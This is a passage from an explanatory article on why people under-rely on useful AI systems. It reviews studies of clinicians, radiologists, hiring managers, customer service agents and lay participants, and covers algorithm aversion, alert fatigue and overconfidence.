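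The tutors' scepticism helped when the AI was wrong. They followed its incorrect verdicts 66% of the time, compared with 76% for lay participants. But the AI was wrong on only four of the 20 examples. When shown only the verdict, the average tutor made about 3.3 errors on the 16 examples the AI got right and 2.6 on the four it got wrong. Lay participants averaged 2.1 and 3.0, so they made fewer errors overall. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI, which would have produced four errors.

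Without AI, the tutors and lay participants both judged praise correctly about 70% of the time, so the tutors had no advantage in accuracy to justify overruling the tool. Tutoring experience may not have caused the difference in reliance, though. The tutors were 22 years old on average and the lay participants 39, and the groups may also have differed in other ways.

### Using AI when it saves no time

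On very simple tasks, people often use AI when they would be as quick without it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total. In the first, people did four short tasks, including adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medalist and summarising a short story. They could use a chatbot just below the answer box, and did so on 47% of the tasks.

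In the second study, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task on average, but it saved only 7.5. On the easier tasks, people with AI took ten seconds longer than people without it, largely because they had to write a prompt. Judged by time alone, much of this use was over-reliance. But the researchers discarded 4.7% of unaided answers as wrong or poor, compared with 2.3% of those produced with AI, so a person who cared more about avoiding mistakes than saving time might still have had a reason to use it.

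Using AI also encouraged people to use it again. In the third study, people who had to do their first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had to do the first two alone. Lee and See described how people who avoid a system learn little about it and go on avoiding it. In this study, people kept using AI without learning that it saved them no time, and those who had started with it were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

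### Why polls of trust are a poor guide

People are not very good at predicting their own use of AI. When Yu and colleagues asked a separate group how they would prefer to do the tasks in the first study, the group chose AI for only 33% of them, 14 percentage points below actual use. On the easier tasks, the gap was between 20% and 38%. The convenience of having the chatbot on the same page probably explains part of the difference. Pew's non-users may also end up using AI more than they expect, especially as companies build it into software these people already have.

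AI use also depends on a person's work. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 26% of adults born between 1997 and 2008 trusted AI information at least most of the time, compared with 21% of those born between 1965 and 1980. But among those with jobs, only 21% of the younger group used AI at work, compared with 39% of the older group. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. The type of job seems to matter more, since 49% of white-collar workers used AI at work, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers.

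Low trust doesn't necessarily lead people to question what a chatbot tells them, either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76% of adults said they could trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an AI model to classify users' replies in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to an answer that contained a claim or recommendation they could check. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases and carried on in the rest.

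The comparison is loose, because the logs cover only people who chose to use a chatbot, and some of them may have checked the answer elsewhere. The logs are also poorly suited to measuring under-reliance. Biswas and Lin counted only answers that received a reply, so their figures omit cases where a user dismissed a good answer and closed the window.

Even people's opinion of a particular chatbot does not always predict whether they follow it. After the experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues asked students how often their chatbot had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. Students whose chatbot had argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations gave an average rating of 4.0, compared with 3.0 among those whose chatbot had been right. Yet the two groups had followed their chatbots equally often in the fifth conversation.

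Asking people how much they trust AI in general cannot detect under-reliance, because their answers don't show how accurate the system is, how accurate they are, or how sure they feel about a particular case. In these experiments, the people who rejected correct advice most often were students and quiz teams who felt sure of a wrong answer, and tutors whose experience gave them no advantage on the task. Unsure people rarely rejected correct advice, and on simple tasks the more common problem was unnecessary use. A hospital that suspects its radiologists of ignoring a useful tool would therefore learn more from checking who was right on the scans where they overruled it than from asking how much they trust AI.

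## What is lost when a useful system is set aside?

What people lose by setting aside an AI system depends on how many of their mistakes it would correct, how many it would introduce, and how often they follow its correct and incorrect advice. Suppose a hospital's doctors read 10,000 scans a year, with the same pattern of right and wrong answers between doctors and AI as in the 100-scan example. On their own, the doctors are right on 7,000. Always following the AI would correct 2,000 of their errors and introduce 500 new ones, a net gain of 1,500 right answers.

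Now suppose the doctors open the tool for only half of the scans. On those scans it offers 1,000 right corrections and 250 wrong ones. If the doctors accept 40% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, they gain 400 right answers and lose 50. The net gain is 350, less than a quarter of the gain from always following the AI.

| How the doctors use the tool | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net gain |
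|---|---|---|---|
| Half of scans, accepting 40% of right corrections | 400 | 50 | 350 |
| All scans, accepting 40% | 800 | 100 | 700 |
| Half of scans, accepting 80% | 800 | 50 | 750 |
| All scans, accepting 80% | 1,600 | 100 | 1,500 |
| All scans, always following the AI | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

The two kinds of under-reliance multiply each other. Getting the doctors to open the tool for every scan adds 350 right answers, and getting them to accept twice as many right corrections adds 400, but doing both adds 1,150. A hospital that persuades its doctors to open the tool may therefore see disappointing results until they also accept more of its good advice.

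The table counts all errors equally, but errors rarely do equal harm. If an error the AI introduces does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as one it could have corrected, the doctors' partial use of the tool is better than always following it.

### Clinicians who keep their first answer

Experiments in medicine suggest that it is not too pessimistic to assume people accept 40% of right corrections. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, pooled six studies in which more than 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's diagnosis and then gave a final one. The professionals assessed knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and three kinds of endoscopy. The researchers simulated the AI, which was right about 80% of the time in the five settings for which they report its accuracy.

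The clinicians kept their own view 72% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, ranging from 56% for spinal X-rays to 87% for knee MRI scans. Accuracy improved most for spinal X-rays, by 9.4 percentage points, and least for knee MRI scans, by 1.0 point. We would expect this pattern if clinicians lost accuracy by rejecting good advice, but the X-ray study had only seven specialists and 12 images.

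Some of the 72% was good judgement, since the AI was often wrong when it disagreed. The clinicians were much better at resisting wrong advice than at accepting right advice. They gave up a right answer only about a fifth as often as they kept one, but when they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their wrong answer. Their odds ratio for rejecting good advice was about 2.0 in the paper's table and 1.75 in its text, compared with 1.6 for the doctor in the example.

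The paper also reports the average gain in accuracy from the advice inconsistently, as 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results section. Over 10,000 cases, those gains would mean 200 or 350 more correct diagnoses. In two of the six settings, accuracy rose even though the AI was less accurate than the average clinician. People can therefore miss a gain in accuracy by ignoring an adviser that is less accurate than they are, if they can tell when it is right.

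Cabitza and colleagues also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 28%, which they classify as poor. When a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts towards the score only if the clinician becomes more confident, so the other 72% are not necessarily cases of inappropriate reliance. For the doctor with 100 scans, 65 cases depend on this condition. The same diagnoses would score 12%, in the lowest of the researchers' six categories, if agreement never raised the doctor's confidence, and 77%, in the highest, if it always did.

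Even a doctor who took all the good advice and rejected all the bad could score as little as 25%. Doctors who are already right and at the top of the confidence scale can't become more confident, and this lowers their score. The 72% figure for disagreements is easier to interpret.

### Why a more accurate AI did not help radiologists

People can also fail to benefit from good predictions even when they pay attention to them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's predictions, or with both. They estimated the probability that each of several conditions was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI had access only to the X-ray. Many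 chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. But seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, and it made them about 4% slower. Clinical history did bring their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' opinion.

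The AI's predictions did influence the radiologists, and the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18% when the predictions were on screen. The radiologists had read about the AI's past performance and seen 50 examples of its output, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted that a condition was almost certainly absent. They did worse when its prediction was intermediate, or when they had been confident before seeing the prediction that the condition was absent. More information should not make a rational person's decisions worse on average, so the researchers looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own.

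The first error was automation neglect, or giving the AI's prediction too little weight. The researchers measured it with an equation for how a radiologist's view changes:

Log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

The odds are the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should change the odds. For someone who combined everything correctly, b and d would both be 1. In the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88.

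Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by six, to 6 to 4, or a 60% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at about 32%. If the threshold for treatment is a 50% chance, the patient goes untreated, even though the radiologist took the AI's prediction into account.

The second error was to ignore the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own, since both had examined the same X-ray. For example, a condition might affect 10% of patients, and a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray might lead a radiologist to put the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence becomes more worried. But the AI has probably detected the same shadow and given it less weight, so the radiologist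 should probably become less worried.

The radiologists made this kind of mistake. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas the best use of the two sources would have lowered them. The researchers calculate that ignoring overlap would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in about 22% of cases.

Someone who only underweights the AI still benefits from it, because they adjust their assessment in the right direction, though not far enough, but someone who ignores overlap can do worse with the AI than without it. In this experiment, automation neglect wasted part of the benefit, and ignoring overlap appears to have cancelled the rest. Simply urging radiologists to give the AI more weight could therefore backfire, because it would also increase the harm when they adjust in the wrong direction.

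Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray, given how the radiologists actually behaved. In the best arrangement, the AI alone or an unaided radiologist read most of the X-rays, and few went to a radiologist with AI help. If the radiologists had combined the information correctly, many more X-rays would have gone to a radiologist with AI help in the best arrangement.

Automation neglect may take a different form elsewhere. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here an AI with unfamiliar workings), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the chance that someone in a photograph was over 21, then told them which answer an AI rated more likely and let them revise the estimate. People revised their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident estimate, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

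The radiology model predicts only small changes to confident estimates, and two other models fitted these data better. The comparison is limited because the participants were not professionals judging images in their own field and saw a recommendation rather than a probability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people everywhere give AI evidence about a quarter of the weight they should.

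### Rejected alerts in a working hospital system

The radiologists in the experiment read old cases with a tool that was new to them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead followed radiologists who used an AI tool on current patients for up to five years. The tool looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. According to figures the researchers cite, the condition kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. The study covers 117,063 scans from eight sites of an American hospital system, more than half of them taken after the tool was introduced.

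When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected about 30% of these alerts at first, but only about 12% by the second year. Even after five years, however, some radiologists rejected half of the alerts while others accepted nearly all of them. Men rejected 18% and women 12%. Rejection rates did not clearly vary with experience.

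It is much less clear that the rejections did harm. The share of patients who died within 30 days, 90 days or a year stayed roughly the same after the hospitals began using the tool, and so did the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot. These figures show no sign of a large benefit that accepting more alerts would have increased. A smaller benefit could easily go undetected, though, because only 1.7% of scans had a rejected alert and the hospitals changed in other ways over the same years.

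Some patients had a second scan within 30 days of a rejected alert. In 65% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed on the second scan that there was no clot, which suggests that many of the rejections were right. In 31%, they agreed there was a clot. But the percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients. Clots can also form or dissolve between scans, and patients who need a second scan so soon are unlikely to be typical.

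The fall in rejections is also ambiguous, because radiologists may have learned from later results that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Either way, reluctance in a short experiment is a poor guide to behaviour two years later. The hospital records also do not show what the radiologists would have decided alone, so some accepted alerts may have made no difference.

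### How large the loss could become

The more an AI system outperforms the people it advises, the more they lose by rejecting its good advice. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. It starts with a brief description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests, and decides when it has enough information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the approach because doctors revise their ideas as information comes in, which multiple-choice questions do not capture.

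Microsoft's diagnostic AI system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. Generalist physicians with access to reference materials were right on 36.1%. KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* (2026) reports that physicians without those materials were right on 22%. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The system's tests would also have cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians' tests.

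Suppose that the physicians' errors in the emergency cases are unrelated to the system's. In 1,000 such cases, the system would offer about 427 right corrections and 92 wrong ones, so physicians who always followed it would gain a net 335 right diagnoses. If they consulted it in half of the cases and accepted its corrections at the rates in the hospital example, they would gain only about 76. Over 10,000 cases, they would miss out on about 2,600 right diagnoses, compared with 1,150 in the hospital example. They would be no more reluctant to accept corrections than in that example, but each rejection would be more likely to be a mistake.

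These results come from simulations, and a real emergency department could be quite different. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the emergency records came from patients who were later admitted and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so they do not represent all emergency patients. The questions and answers were in writing. When a patient's file did not contain an answer, the software that supplied the information could make one up. The answer key also had errors. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the records corrected the reference diagnosis in 13.

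The comparison with physicians also needs care because a generalist who saw one of the journal's most baffling patients would normally call a specialist. In an emergency, choosing a safe treatment can matter more than naming the disease, and the study did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft has announced a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with the system directly. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the company's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, expects major deployments in 2027. If the system does half as well with real patients as in the simulation, doctors' willingness to accept its advice will matter a great deal.

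### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Outside medicine, the clearest evidence that overruling a useful system does harm comes from recruitment. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it by, for example, hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 15% longer.

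When managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled a hiring test more often hired people who left sooner. A manager may have good reasons to overrule the test, since an applicant with a poor score might be impressive in an interview or know the work from a previous job. But if managers mostly made exceptions for such reasons, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed at least as long.

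The study undermines the idea that experienced people generally know when to make an exception. Mistaken exceptions led to higher turnover at the firms and denied applicants with good scores jobs they would probably have kept. The study does not establish that managers should have no discretion. Some individual exceptions were probably wise, and an employer may care about things other than how long people stay.

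### When leaving the tool alone is a good decision

An experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba shows why low use does not always mean a large loss. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. These agents could send, edit or ignore the drafts.

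The agents used the assistant in only 21.5% of their chats, and 17.9% never used it. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of having the assistant from the effect of using it, which they estimated from the agents whose use rose because they had access.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 8.2% shorter | 32.3% shorter |
| Length of the whole chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.2% shorter |
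| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.042 higher | 0.184 higher |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | No clear change | No clear change |

The effects of use are about four times those of access, but the agents who chose to use the assistant may have been those it suited best. We therefore can't infer from the estimate what would have happened if the others had used it, or conclude that the company lost three-quarters of the benefit to under-reliance.

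The differences between agents weaken that conclusion further. Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into five groups by their customer ratings before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the lowest-rated fifth but lowered them by 0.28 points among the highest-rated fifth, whose customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem. The assistant seems to have disrupted the best agents' work, as those who used it spent more time away in other chats and took longer to reply.

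The best agents also used the assistant least, in about 18% of their chats, compared with 39% among the weakest. Their reluctance probably protected their customers from worse service. If Alibaba had set a target of 100% use for everyone, it might have harmed the agents already doing well. Greater use is more likely to help the weakest agents, who gained the most from the assistant but still didn't use it in most of their chats.

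The assistant made chats faster and improved ratings, but it did not reduce the number of customers who came back with the same problem, perhaps because it gave agents no new powers to solve it. When an agent ignored the assistant, the customer therefore lost some time and perhaps a friendlier conversation, but this usually did not affect whether they got a refund.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

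In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more road deaths. They modelled US road deaths over several decades. In almost every scenario, allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

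The model was about when governments should allow driverless cars, but passengers can cause the same delay by refusing to ride in them. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Suppose driverless cars halved the risk of death per mile, but public reluctance kept them from driving a tenth of all miles. That reluctance would cause about 2,000 extra deaths a year. Many of those killed would be pedestrians or people in other cars who had no say in the decision.

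Evidence now suggests that some driverless cars are much more than 10% safer than human drivers. A 2025 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over 56.7 million miles to January 2025, the taxis had about 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death.

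That distance is still too short to measure deaths on their own. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect human drivers to cause fewer than one death over the same distance. The results also cover only one company's cars in a few cities, and someone who avoids a different company's untested car is not necessarily under-relying on it.

A more serious objection to the argument for early release is that if a car only slightly safer than a human driver kills a child, the public may reject driverless cars for years, including much safer ones that arrive later. An early launch would then cause some of the delay it was supposed to prevent. The objection is much weaker for a car that prevents most serious crashes, because each year of waiting allows more preventable crashes, and the car itself has fewer crashes to frighten people.

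### Losses that build up over time

Under-reliance can also widen the gap between people who benefit from AI and people who don't. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists ranged from accepting nearly all alerts to rejecting half of them. If the alerts are usually right, some patients receive worse care because of who is on duty. Patients' preferences may add to the gap, since poorer people in the Quinnipiac University poll were more likely to want only a human to read their scans.

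Unequal use does the most harm when the people who most need a system avoid it. Someone who can afford a lawyer loses little by refusing to ask a chatbot about a tenancy agreement, but a tenant who can't may have no other help. At Alibaba, by contrast, the weakest agents used the assistant most, and it narrowed the gap in customer ratings between them and the best agents.

An organisation may also cancel an under-used system, taking it away from the people who use it well. Suppose the hospital in the opening example pays £150,000 a year for its tool and values each additional right answer at £200. If the doctors always followed the tool, it would be worth £300,000 a year. With a net gain of only 350 right answers, it is worth £70,000, so a sensible finance director would cancel it.

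The hospital may then wrongly conclude that the AI was inaccurate. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet a trial that compared only radiologists with and without AI help would have found no benefit. A hospital should therefore check how accurate a tool was by itself before abandoning it.

People who avoid a system also miss the experience that might change their minds, as Lee and See described. At Alibaba, use of the assistant rose steadily over the four weeks, and in the hospital system, rejections fell by more than half within two years. These trends are consistent with people learning from use, but they do not prove that people came to trust the systems for good reasons.

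Even regular users may learn slowly when the important cases are rare. After the embolism tool arrived, the median radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI detected a clot in roughly one scan in ten, which comes to about seven alerts a year. A radiologist who rejects one or two of them may never find out whether that was a mistake, because fewer than 4% of patients had another scan within 30 days.

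## Why do people turn away from systems that would help them?

Some people turn away from a useful AI system because they think it is worse than it is, often after watching it make mistakes. Others overrate their own judgement, or have had so many false alarms that they no longer check the real ones. People can also refuse a system they know is more accurate, perhaps because they want to stay in control, think their own case is unusual, or distrust the company that made it. Several of these causes can affect the same person at once, and few experiments separate them cleanly.

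### Seeing a system make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency and ran the best-known test of it in *Algorithm Aversion*.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They predicted real students' percentile rank among their classmates from eight facts, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. One group first made 15 predictions and learned how accurate they were. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1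 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves, although those errors were larger on average. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were still among those least likely to choose it. The same thing happened when people chose between the model and a stranger, and in a second task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people made nearly twice as much error as the model.

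Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The table uses their data to compare how often people in the first study expected a prediction to fall within five percentiles of the truth with how often it did, as estimated from the average bonus each method would have earned.

| | Model's predictions | Own predictions |
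|---|---|---|
| Expected by people who had seen no results | 47% | 37% |
| Expected by people who had seen only these results | 28% | 27% |
| Actual | 18% | 14% |

Experience made people's opinion of the model more accurate but their choices worse. Before seeing any results, people overestimated both the model and themselves, but correctly rated the model higher. Afterwards, they had corrected about two-thirds of their error about the model but less than half of their error about themselves. People who had seen only the model's results expected it to succeed 28% of the time and themselves 33% of the time, so betting on themselves was consistent with their beliefs.

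That doesn't explain everyone's choice. People who had seen both sets of results still expected the model to do slightly better than they would (37% to 32%), but they tended to bet on themselves. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

High expectations of machines may make their mistakes more disappointing. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, students were told that they would judge 200 slides with help from either an automated aid or a previous participant, and that this helper was not perfect. They expected the automated aid to make about 14 mistakes and the human about 46. If each made 30, the aid would disappoint the students while the human would exceed their expectations.

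Students who had worked with an aid were reluctant to rely on it even when they knew it had outperformed them. As the first section described, 81% bet on their own answers after learning that the aid had done far better. Dzindolet and colleagues also cite a 1999 experiment in which 67% of students chose to ignore an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

The experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues is an imperfect guide to present-day AI. Their first model's predictions fell outside the range that earned a payment for more than four students in five, so people who watched it mostly saw it fail. Betting on themselves instead cost participants only 40 cents on average. The researchers did not test a system many times more accurate than its users, and they suppose that a large enough advantage would persuade people to use it. People also don't always give up on a failing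 system too soon, since the quiz teams described earlier usually muted an unreliable AI teammate later than they should have.

### When people prefer an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave the same advice more weight if they believed an algorithm had produced it than if they believed other people had. Most of the researchers' colleagues had expected the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds, and could then revise their guess. Some were told that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came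 from other people.

People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's on tasks that seem less suited to machines. When they predicted where songs would rank in the charts, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.37 and other people's advice 0.21. When they predicted how much someone would like a possible date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues then asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the dating experiment, and on average the researchers predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice.

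The two sets of findings conflict less than their titles suggest. The people who took advice from an algorithm in these experiments had never seen it make a mistake. The comparison groups in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues hadn't either, and Logg and colleagues point out that those groups chose the algorithm more often than the human.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between it and their own judgement. A person can therefore trust an algorithm more than a stranger but still trust their own judgement most. Logg and colleagues also found that national security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

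People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely on algorithms too little. The 163-pound estimate was the average of 415 guesses, and the true weight was 164 pounds. People should have given that estimate far more weight than one person's guess, but they moved less than halfway towards it even when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's advice, though moving halfway would usually be more accurate. So part of what looks like resistance to AI is a reluctance to take advice from anyone.

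Later reviews suggest that aversion is weaker than it was and depends heavily on the task. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations more negatively than to the alternative. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the alternative would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Responses were most negative for robots and in areas such as transport and public safety. The difference had nearly disappeared in the most recent years, especially for judgements of competence, and it was smaller in more realistic studies.

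A second meta-analysis, covering more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people, offers a rule for when each response occurs. MIT Sloan reports that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment, such as predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that aversion occurs if either condition isn't met. The rule fits many results, but it rests on comparing studies whose tasks also differ in other ways. Preferring a human isn't always under-reliance, since the human may be better at the task.

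### False alarms

As the first section explained, when a condition is rare, even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms, and staff then learn to dismiss them. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to watch for a dangerous infection that 1% of patients have. The tool detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 10% of uninfected patients. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who are infected and 990 of the 9,900 who are not, so one in twelve of its 1,080 alarms is real.

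Improving detection would hardly change that proportion. Even if the tool caught every infection, only one alarm in eleven would be real. Halving the share of healthy patients it flags would help more, raising the figure to about two in thirteen. Without either change, the tool would still seem far more trustworthy on a ward where 10% of patients were infected, because half of its alarms would be real. Staff on two wards can therefore form opposite opinions of the same tool that accurately reflect what they have seen.

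Ignoring the alarms may still be a mistake. If each check takes five minutes, staff spend an hour for every infected patient they find, which is worthwhile if the infection is often fatal. But staff deal with false alarms on every shift and only occasionally see the benefit of checking. If they end up checking one alarm in twelve at random, they will find seven or eight of the 90 infected patients the tool flagged.

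In a 2014 study, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 prescription alerts at American outpatient clinics, including warnings about allergies and duplicate drugs. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged 53% to be appropriate, which leaves the other 47% of the sample as potential cases of under-reliance. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function, so the total number of overrides is a poor measure of the harm they do.

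The number of alerts also affects how people respond. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. This is alert fatigue, in which people who receive many uninformative alerts pay less attention to all of them.

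Most of these alerts came from fixed rules rather than AI, and a more accurate system should raise fewer false alarms. The radiologists using the pulmonary embolism tool rejected fewer alerts over time, but they received too few to cause fatigue.

### Overrating one's own skill

Dzindolet and colleagues propose that people decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. Someone who judges an AI system's reliability correctly can therefore still under-rely on it if they overrate their own.

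He and colleagues looked for this in the logic-question experiment described in the section on measurement. After the first six questions, they asked participants how many they had got right with the AI's help and compared each guess with the true score. Of the 249 participants, 101 guessed too high.

| Guess about own score | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
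| Too low | 72% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Correct | 61% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Too high | 45% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

In a study by He et al., participants who overestimated their own performance took correct AI advice less than half as often as the others when their own answer was wrong. The researchers link this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. Among the quarter of participants with the lowest scores, 73% overestimated their performance, compared with 11% in the top quarter.

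The last column shows that these people, who rejected the AI when it was right, were also the worst at resisting it when it was wrong. Too much faith in their own answers should have made them good at resisting wrong advice, so this result suggests that they also had trouble telling good arguments from bad.

The researchers' measure of overconfidence may also exaggerate its effect. Suppose two people each answer two questions correctly, disagree with the AI on two others that it gets right, and believe they finished with four right answers. The first accepts both corrections, scores four and counts as accurate. The second rejects both, scores two and counts as overconfident. Both gave themselves the same score, but rejecting the advice put the second person in the overconfident group, so some of the link between overconfidence and under-reliance is built into the measure.

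He and colleagues also tested a tutorial. Participants answered four practice questions, then saw the correct answers and an explanation of why any wrong choice was wrong. Among people who had initially misjudged their scores, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 people who had overestimated their scores then followed correct AI advice more often, with relative AI reliance rising from 0.24 to 0.36, and their accuracy rose from 46% to 51%. Neither of these two increases met the study's threshold for statistical significance.

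The tutorial seemed to backfire for the 37 people who had underrated themselves. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 55% and their relative AI reliance from 0.68 to 0.45. The researchers suggest that these people learned they were better than they had thought, and that seeing the AI make a mistake during the tutorial may also have put them off.

Chance could account for part of both changes. People who were lucky on the first six questions were more likely to have underestimated their score, and would probably have done worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. The reverse is true of people who were unlucky. The analysis compared each group with its own earlier results rather than with similar people who had no tutorial. When the researchers compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no clear effect.

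A 2025 study by Andrew Caplin and colleagues provides better evidence that self-assessment matters. Participants judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Kovach and colleagues report that, among people of equal ability, how much AI help benefited them depended on how accurately they assessed their own ability.

### Holding on to a first judgement

Kovach and colleagues used the same photographs in their July 2026 experiment and found that people may change their minds very little even when they think well of the AI. Each participant judged 160 photographs. Their first estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 61.8% of the photographs, and their revised estimates for 66.2%. The AI was right on 76.3% and was more accurate than the first estimates of 98.4% of participants, so nearly everyone would have done better by always adopting its answer. On average, people achieved less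 than a third of that improvement.

The main reason is that people usually kept their first estimate, leaving it unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Often they had no need to change it because the AI agreed with them. But the AI disagreed with their first estimate in about 37.5% of cases, so even if every revision followed a disagreement, people kept their estimate in more than four out of ten disagreements.

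As described in the previous section, people moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident estimate, but they rarely moved far enough to change their answer. When people put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less and the AI chose "over 21", their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%, which still favored "under 21". People who started just below 50% moved by only about eight points, but that was often enough to take them above 50%.

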